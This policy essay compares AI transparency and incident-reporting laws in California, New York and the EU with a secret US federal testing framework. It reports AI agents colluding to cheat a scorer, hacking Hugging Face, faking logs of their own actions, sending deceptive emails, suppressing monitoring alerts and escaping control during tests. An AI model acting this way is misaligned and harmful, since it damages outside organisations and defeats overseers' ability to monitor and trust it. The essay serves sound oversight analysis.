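New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It mainly adds a dedicated office within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must register with the office, which will report publicly each year. Illinois has also passed a frontier-model law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common to all three states' laws. It calls mandatory transparency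 the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

If a company can post one document for every state, a second or third state's requirements add little for the public, except that another attorney general can act if California's doesn't. They also increase the risk that confidential filings will leak. If each of three offices had a 2% chance per year of leaking a document, the chance that at least one would leak it in a given year would be almost 6%. Redactions also have to match, because a passage hidden in California will still become public if the company must publish it in Illinois.

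The table compares the main flows. The last row describes the federal framework of August 2026, as far as press reports have revealed it.

| Item | Recipient | Timing | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework | Everyone | Reviewed yearly, with material changes published within 30 days | Public, with explained redactions |
| California: transparency report | Everyone | At or before release | Public, with explained redactions |
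| California: summary of internal-use risk | OES | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Confidential and exempt from records requests |
| EU: notice of a model above the computing threshold | The Commission | Within two weeks | The Commission is to publish a list of models |
| EU: Model Documentation Form | Downstream providers, and authorities on request | Ready by release, then kept up to date | Confidential, with publication encouraged |
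| EU: Safety and Security Model Report | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Summary where necessary |
| New York: registration | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Under an Act that takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yearly public report by the office |
| US federal framework: access to the model | Selected officials, and perhaps "trusted partners" | Up to 30 days before release | Nobody has to publish anything |

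### One biology finding in two jurisdictions

Suppose a large developer finds on 1 March that an unreleased model gives expert-level help with making a dangerous pathogen. Its staff already use the model for research, and the developer plans to release it with safeguards in California and the EU on 1 June.

| Date | OES in California | AI Office in the EU | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: the test | Nothing | Nothing about biology, though it may know that the model exists | Nothing |
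| 31 March: quarterly filing | A summary, if the developer assessed this as a risk of internal use | Nothing new | Nothing |
| 1 June: release | The same report as the public | The full Model Report, or an interim one | A summary of the assessment and its results |
| About three weeks later | Nothing new | The full report, if it was late | Nothing new |

OES could be the first regulator to learn of the danger, two months before release, but this depends on how the developer classifies its test and when the test takes place. SB 53 requires a summary of assessments of risk "resulting from internal use". A developer could say that it had tested the model only to prepare for release, in which case OES might learn nothing until the public did. If the test had taken place on 2 April, the next quarterly summary might not have been due until the end of June, after the release.

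The AI Office learns later than OES but gets far more information. It could look at the sample answers, ask for more of them and run its own tests on the model. OES would have a summary, which might be a single paragraph, and SB 53 gives it no express right to demand the evidence behind it.

Neither system requires the developer to publish the biological details, and the release rule described earlier would favour withholding them. The public summary could state that the model crossed the company's threshold for biological risk, and list the safeguards the company added and who checked them.

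If the developer made the same discovery in September, three months after release, the EU code would require an updated Model Report, because the developer could no longer rely on its old reasons for calling the risk acceptable. In California, only a new or substantially modified model triggers a transparency report, so the June report could stay online unchanged. The ban on materially misleading statements might oblige the company to correct it, but the law is unclear on this. California could fix this by requiring developers to correct a published assessment within, say, 30 days.

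### A rulebook that only the participants have read

By contrast, the federal government keeps even the rules secret. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, requires agencies to maintain a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered", after consulting other officials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, agencies also had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for access to covered models before release.

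The AI framework was finished on time. The White House went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others in early August, and doesn't plan to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that the framework was expected to set terms for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property during a pre-release review of up to 30 days.

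Citing unnamed sources, Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that covered models are apparently closed ones with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, though nobody has clearly defined either term. Companies were told to submit models close to launch rather than earlier versions. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and employees, apparently including the developer's own, would have limited access. Limiting employees' access would partly address the internal-use problem that SB 53 leaves to a quarterly summary, but only for a month and only if the developer volunteers.

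The pathogen finding might not enter this process, because the benchmarks in the order concern cyber capabilities. A model dangerous only in biology might not count as covered, and a developer outside the process has no way to check.

The federal arrangement could also override state law. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a review agreement counted as such a contract and barred a developer from disclosing officials' findings, the developer could perhaps leave them out of its California report. Readers would have trouble noticing the omission, because the agreement's terms would also be secret.

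### The case for secrecy and the objections to it

The White House argues that national security tests can contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This is a good reason to keep the tests secret. Suppose the NSA tests a model by asking it to exploit 40 software flaws, some of which nobody has repaired. Publishing the test would reveal those unrepaired flaws to attackers, and it could also show foreign governments what the NSA knows. Developers could train their models to do well, or deliberately badly, on the published questions. A company may also refuse to lend the government an unreleased model if doing so would reveal its launch date.

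None of these reasons justifies keeping the whole framework secret. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review lasts, which officials run it, what legal authority they rely on or how a company can apply. Publishing a threshold might help a developer keep a model just below it, but the companies most able to do that have already seen the rules, so secrecy mainly disadvantages everyone else. A White House spokesperson also defended withholding unclassified material, telling reporters that officials wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone just because it was unclassified.

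Even developers that take part may learn little. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", that the order sets no deadlines for a response, and that a developer has little ability to challenge a decision that its model is covered. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither side has to publish the results or say whether a company took part. Sam Altman chose to disclose that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". Customers can't tell from his statement what officials tested, what they found or whether OpenAI changed anything.

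In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). They included the consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity. They argued in their letter that secrecy would damage public trust and entrench the biggest companies, and that Congress should be involved.

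The groups share the demand but have different concerns. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped lead the letter, sees the framework as a rulebook for protecting the public, and says it "doesn't work" if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's approach. Publication would help address both concerns, because readers could see whether the rules are too weak, as Americans for Responsible Innovation suspects, and whether officials can use them to hold up a product they dislike.

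Smaller companies have a more practical complaint about the framework, which, Nolan reports, appears to exclude models with openly published weights. The exclusion spares these models' developers a review, but customers may come to prefer closed models that look government-approved. It also means the framework doesn't cover the open Chinese models that worry Washington most.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the government listed 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of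 them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the list includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

The government relied on exemptions for classified material, for information that other laws protect, and for internal deliberations. The exemption for internal deliberations usually covers exchanges within the government, but officials had taken several companies through the framework, so a judge may well ask whether it is still internal. The exemption for classified material may be harder to overcome, because courts tend to defer to officials on what would harm national security. But the government also said that it couldn't release any part of the 60 pages, which is hard to believe because the document presumably includes some ordinary procedure.

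The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, argues that this oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would still need the NSA's knowledge of cyberattacks, so the NSA could run the classified tests while the civilian agency published the rules, heard appeals and announced which models had completed a review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says about the order that the country shouldn't accept high-stakes AI on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence.

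### Anthropic and the UK institute

No UK law obliges a developer to submit a model for testing, which is why Anthropic could turn down the AI Security Institute in September 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models. The secret framework added to these fears, because nobody outside it knew whether an allied government could be a "trusted partner" with early access. If the UK doesn't qualify, its officials may have to rely on American tests whose results nobody has to publish.

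On the same day, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had reviewed the cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. So it was willing to be examined, but wanted to choose who did it. A private auditor may be just as skilled as the institute, but the institute answers to an elected government and knows things about attackers that its government won't share with a non-profit.

A developer can still legitimately doubt a government tester's ability to contain its models. In July the institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards for an evaluation. The models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute has since started building new network controls and live monitoring. Removing safeguards is often the right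 way to test a model, but the tester then needs containment at least as good as the developer's.

### What makes a regulator a safe recipient

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says a government body that receives safety information should be able to protect it, understand it, act on it, and do so impartially. Several co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, at least when they wrote it, so the list reflects a developer's concerns as well as a government's. It is still a useful test for the public to apply.

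SB 53 requires OES to take "all necessary precautions" to protect the summaries it receives, but sets no security standard and no deadline for deleting old ones. The EU's AI Act is more specific. Officials may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data once they no longer need it. A developer could reasonably ask California to match these rules before it sends the state anything more detailed than a summary.

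Lack of expertise is a bigger problem for OES, which is used to dealing with wildfires and earthquakes. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that OES and the attorney general both need specialists to judge catastrophic AI risks. In February 2026 OES hadn't yet released its official reporting system, so companies had to use contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined OES. One expert can ask a developer good follow-up questions, but can't test every large developer's models.

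Officials who understand a summary may still be unable to act on it. LawAI says that OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate unless somebody has broken the law. If the 31 March summary said that hundreds of employees can use the pathogen model without safeguards, that could be legal. OES could ask the company to restrict access, but the company could decline.

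The Carnegie report treats SB 53 as an example of "trust but verify", but the law's text supports trust better than verification. Ziosi and co-authors partly concede this, calling the law a first step and saying California must strengthen its system for evaluating models. In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to require independent verification of safety frameworks, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. On 18 November he released recommendations that would require outside testing during training, development and deployment, and let the state order an emergency shutdown, but these still need legislation. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that he had also signed two laws, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the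 other a register of AI auditors.

It is hard to keep regulators impartial because developers and governments hire from the same small group of experts. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who worked on the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the project, has joined OpenAI. Both finished their work on the report before moving, and it discloses the moves, so they are no reason to dismiss it. But it would be a serious problem if an official read five developers' confidential filings and then joined one of those developers. Banning such moves for a year or two would help, but it would also make hiring harder for agencies that already struggle to recruit.

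Limits on reuse are also meant to stop officials from using a developer's safety filing to punish it for something else. A developer might worry about this if it is in a dispute with the government. TechRadar reports that President Trump tried to blacklist Anthropic during a dispute with the company.

### Using a filing again and passing it on

SB 53 contains little about how the state may reuse an internal-use summary. The attorney general, who enforces the law, could want the summaries as evidence. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. Whether or not that case relies on such summaries, other companies will probably let their lawyers edit the next ones more heavily.

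Kolt and colleagues recognise that a duty to report test results can discourage rigorous testing. They suggest a safe harbour that would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in reporting. A developer shouldn't face a claim merely because it promptly told OES about the pathogen result, but the report shouldn't excuse its negligence if it then leaves the model unprotected and someone steals it.

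California's attorney general and OES may send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and relevant state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The clause that allows this doesn't mention internal-use summaries. If OES learned about the pathogen model on 31 March, it is unclear whether it could tell the state's public health department or federal biosecurity experts. A cautious official might wait until somebody was hurt, because the case would then be an incident that OES may report.

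The clause doesn't mention foreign governments or other developers either. The EU's Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if the two sides have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. That would be a sensible condition for California too, though foreign agreements are usually a federal matter. Having the developer send the same report to several governments itself would often be simpler.

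Kolt and colleagues propose that different recipients get different information. For biology, only the government would see which papers and datasets a developer trained its model on and how it improved particular biological abilities in the model. Test results and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that share their own, in some cases without the company's name. Within government, a developer could send dangerous details to the biosecurity agency rather than to every participating office.

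This protects trade secrets better than it protects the public, because the material shared with competitors would include evidence that a model can describe which pathogens are most hazardous and easiest to obtain. Another developer needs to know that this kind of test found a problem and how to run the test safely, but seldom needs the model's answer.

California could close its gap by letting OES pass a summary to any agency that can reduce the risk and agrees to keep the summary equally confidential. The agency would need a court order to use it for anything else. OES would record who received the summary, why, and when they must delete it. It would normally tell the developer, unless that would interfere with an investigation. For the pathogen model, the health department might receive two sentences about the type of threat, while a federal laboratory might receive the full summary and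 a request to test the model.

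## Incident reports and employees who raise concerns

California lets officials share incident reports more freely than quarterly summaries. But developers must report an incident only if it meets a legal definition, and state officials said the best-known AI incident of 2026 did not meet it.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a broader definition. It counts events that caused real harm and also near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. A report on either kind involves six steps:

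1. Detection: someone notices the event. This may be the developer, the victim or an outside researcher.
2. Trigger: the developer decides whether the law requires a report.
3. Deadline: the developer has a set time to file.
4. Contents: the developer describes the event in as much detail as the law demands.
5. Investigation: someone finds out why it happened.
6. Lessons: other developers learn the cause and look for the same weakness in their own systems.

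### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages and worked together to cheat the automatic scorer. About 1,200 agents took part, and some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

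The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July without OpenAI's knowledge, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI says it didn't determine until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. It announced the incident the next day, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

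OpenAI also notified EU authorities. California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's September policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

### Why California didn't require a report

Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature defined four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
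- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The breach is not known to have killed or injured anyone, so deception is the only ground that comes close to requiring a report. The agents researched how to fake the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small-scale faking in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception, so the law's exception for tests might not apply. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and that a few faked entries didn't make a catastrophe much more likely. Goyal and colleagues say no report was mandatory because the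 law focuses narrowly on death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation.

The definition also wouldn't cover a foreign government's theft of a frontier model's weights until somebody got hurt. The thief could have been using the model for months by then.

Federal law doesn't fill these gaps. CNA explains that a US company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless there was a data breach, harm to consumers or an effect on investors. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material, but privately held developers don't have this duty.

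### Three sets of deadlines

The EU requires reports on a wider range of incidents. Under the Code of Practice, a developer has 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights. It has two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and a reasonable suspicion is enough, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, which seems to fit the Hugging Face case best, is five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

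New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Negotiators kept this deadline in the final bill but dropped provisions on whistleblowers and outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

| | California (SB 53) | EU Code of Practice | New York (RAISE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main triggers | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Serious harm to people, rights, property or the environment, disruption of infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach | A "critical safety incident" |
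| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2, 5 or 15 days for the triggers above | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer becomes aware of it | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| Recipient | OES, or the police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | AI Office | Office in the Department of Financial Services |

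New York's 72-hour deadline is short but may start late. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, wrote before the final amendment that the 72 hours start when the developer itself determines that an incident has occurred. Suppose a developer discovers on 5 September that its model caused a serious cybersecurity breach, and its lawyers decide on 25 September that this is a reportable incident. If the breach met the EU, California and New York definitions, the EU report would be due on 10 September, California's on 20 September and New York's on 28 September. New York could prevent this delay by starting the 72 hours once the developer has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident.

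California requires only four items in an incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. New York will require the same four, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Neither list includes the victim, the cause or the repair. Smaller developers must also report incidents in California, but SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers.

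In the EU, developers must also report what they are doing about the problem. The European Commission published a form for this in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). Developers also have to track relevant information before anything goes wrong. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that early signs of an incident are often scattered and may be lost by the time the developer learns of the incident.

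### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

No law required an outside investigation of the breach, so OpenAI could set limits on the one it invited. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at its offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models.

| Term | What OpenAI allowed | What this left out |
|---|---|---|
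| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance | OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs |
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July | Earlier incidents during training, and the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure |
| Evidence | More than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning | A small share of the agents' activity that the data didn't capture |
| Models | Experiments on other models | Queries to the main model involved |
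| Publication | A public report, from which OpenAI could redact any non-public information | All but 30 excerpts of raw reasoning |

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data. The extra time let them correct a mistake. They had assumed that "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, was a stage of some joint project, but on the third visit they learned that it was a name for an agent, usually one that had helped to organise the others. The researchers also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

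The ban on querying the main model was probably the most serious limit. A transcript shows what an agent did, but to find out why, an investigator might repeat the task with one instruction changed and see whether the agent still attacked. OpenAI could reasonably have worried about giving outsiders a model that had just helped hack another company, but its own staff could have run the tests in a sealed environment.

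The redaction terms were broad but fairly open. The researchers could describe the scope of their work, and they state at the start of their report that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR calls on developers to log such incidents and trace the worst ones back to the training and working conditions that produced them. It would like independent researchers to do this work, or at least review it. The July investigation couldn't trace causes that far back because the incidents during training were outside its scope.

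### Telling the victims

OpenAI's models also accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to the California complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). ITPro counts this among the admissions that followed the news about Hugging Face. That news broke in the second half of July, so the public learned of the Australian case at least two weeks after it happened.

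A victim needs to hear of a break-in sooner than a regulator does, since a regulator can often wait two weeks for a careful account. Until the victim hears, it can't change its passwords, check what the agents read or warn the people in its records. California and New York require incident reports to the state but not to the victim. Every US state has a law on breaches of personal data, but those laws might not help a foreign government or cover files that contain no personal data.

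By October OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised access linked to its systems, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). It added that a notice didn't always mean the agents had reached confidential information. Warning organisations early is the right approach, since an unnecessary warning is better for a victim than a late one. A law could require a one-paragraph notice within two or three days of a reasonable suspicion and leave the details for later.

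### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach and related incidents. He relies on broader laws than SB 53. He claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about safety and letting its agents into other organisations' systems. He also claims that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

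Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents OpenAI has reported as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court might count differently, but Bonta's other demands matter more. He wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants it to set up monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

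OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major developer has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta's office says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

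OpenAI itself supplied some of the evidence. It told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Seeing these disclosures used in a lawsuit may make other developers more guarded. But Bonta is also suing over OpenAI's public promises about safety, and a developer that promised less would be less exposed to that claim.

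### What GovAI would change

GovAI makes seven recommendations to lawmakers in the US and the EU. The right-hand column applies them to the July breach.

| Recommendation | Likely effect in a case like Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The developer has to report even if nobody was hurt |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The developer can't avoid reporting because the breach began in a test |
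| Require independent investigations of serious cases | The developer has less power to limit the questions |
| Make it easier to attribute agents to their operator | The victim learns sooner whose agents broke in |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators have fewer gaps in the evidence |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | The developer has less to lose by reporting |
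| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | Other developers can fix the same weakness |

The proposal on near misses would have made the most difference to California, but it could produce too many reports. If ten developers each reported 80 incidents a year, OES would receive about three every working day. Developers could instead report minor cases in a quarterly list and immediately report cases in which a model entered a system without permission or disabled its monitoring.

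Developers can already share lessons through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says the details of how this arrangement is used are unclear. After the July breach, other developers mainly needed to know that supposedly isolated agents could communicate through a shared tool, and a one-page warning could have covered that.

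GovAI's list also focuses on the companies that train frontier models. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that businesses that deploy models should report incidents too, because developers of open-weight models often can't see what happens once others run them. They also warn that RAISE gives some parties a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports less burdensome to file.

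### No-blame reporting and liability

Other industries have tried to make reporting less risky. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares nine safety-critical industries, including how they handle near misses and whether the agency that receives the reports is also a regulator. In US aviation, pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation that a pilot reports promptly, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

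A pilot who makes an unintentional mistake is in a different position from a company that decides to test dangerous agents in a weak sandbox. If a promise of no blame covered that decision, Hugging Face might have to bear the consequences of a risk that OpenAI took.

A rough calculation shows what a safe harbour would do. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits over a reportable incident to cost it $20 million, an invented figure. If it hides the incident and someone finds out, it pays the same $20 million plus a $1 million penalty, the maximum under SB 53.

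| Rule | Cost if it reports | Cost if someone exposes it | Chance of exposure above which reporting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's maximum penalty | $20 million | $21 million | 95% |
| Safe harbour that cuts the cost of reported incidents to $2 million | $2 million | $21 million | 10% |
| No safe harbour, but a $100 million penalty for hiding | $20 million | $120 million | 17% |

Under the first rule, a developer that cared only about money would report an incident only if it was almost certain that someone would expose it. A safe harbour changes this, but a much larger penalty for hiding incidents works nearly as well and lets victims keep their claims. Kolt and colleagues suggest that voluntary schemes could add a further incentive by taking a deposit from developers when they join and returning it gradually as they take part in good faith.

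Confidential, no-blame reporting suits near misses because nobody needs compensation and the main value is the lesson learned. When an incident harms someone, the victim should be notified promptly and keep the right to sue, and the public should get a summary once the weakness is fixed. The developer could still get a lower penalty for reporting early.

### Employees as senders

Whether an incident is exposed depends partly on employees, who are often the only people outside management who know about it. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

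The law protects them if they take this information to the attorney general, a federal authority, one of their managers, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. It doesn't list journalists, outside auditors or OES, although OES receives the incident reports.

If the developer's published framework promises human review, the expert who has stopped reading the training code changes she approves could tell the attorney general, because SB 53 holds a large developer to its framework. If the framework doesn't mention code review, she would need grounds to believe there is a catastrophic danger, which is much harder to establish. This part of SB 53 wouldn't protect her if she told METR.

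Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern, and show the reports every quarter to directors and officers, except any whom the employee has accused.

An employee who sues over retaliation must show that her disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule helps employees a lot, because the developer usually holds the records of how it made the decision.

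Signatories of the EU Code must also protect whistleblowers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang all worked on safety teams. Diario TI's *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that the three had shared sensitive information with an outside AI evaluation group.

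Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

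Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026), the three researchers also denied being the source of a news article about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model.

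OpenAI said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the fired employees described, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

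Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an auditor can still send something he shouldn't, and an employer can use a minor breach as an excuse to fire a critic. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep personnel matters private, but outsiders then can't check its account. More immediately, if its remaining staff don't know which conversations broke the rules, their safest course is to say less to every auditor.

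OpenAI's January 2026 policy on raising concerns allows staff to approach regulators, police and lawmakers without telling the company first. It also treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information as a violation. As with SB 53, contact with the authorities is clearly protected, but contact with an auditor may not be. SB 53 might give Korbak some protection for warnings he gave his managers, if he was a covered employee and the danger was serious enough, but a court would have to decide that.

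### A lawful route to an auditor

An auditor can often understand a technical concern better than an attorney general's office can, so the law should protect employees who approach one. A workable route would need five things:

- A written list of what staff may share. Test results and monitoring failures might be on it, while model weights and users' conversations would need separate approval.
- A recipient with a duty of confidentiality. California's new register of AI auditors could help to define who qualifies.
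- A private channel. Staff should be able to contact the auditor without telling a manager, and the auditor should keep a record that a court or a neutral reviewer can inspect later.
- Legal protection. California could add registered auditors to SB 53's list of recipients, with the same burden of proof for the developer.
- Written reasons for any dismissal connected with such contact, and a neutral review before it takes effect. The developer could suspend the person's access in the meantime.

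Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI works in almost the opposite way. Its rule on employees outside the approved list protects trade secrets, but it also lets the company find out which employees are worried.

Developers could fairly object that a private channel would make leaks easier, so the protection should not cover anyone who sends more material than the concern requires or passes material to a competitor. An employee who makes an honest mistake about these limits should get a warning first. In Korbak's case, a neutral reviewer could have read his messages to METR and decided whether they went beyond his job, without publishing any of them.
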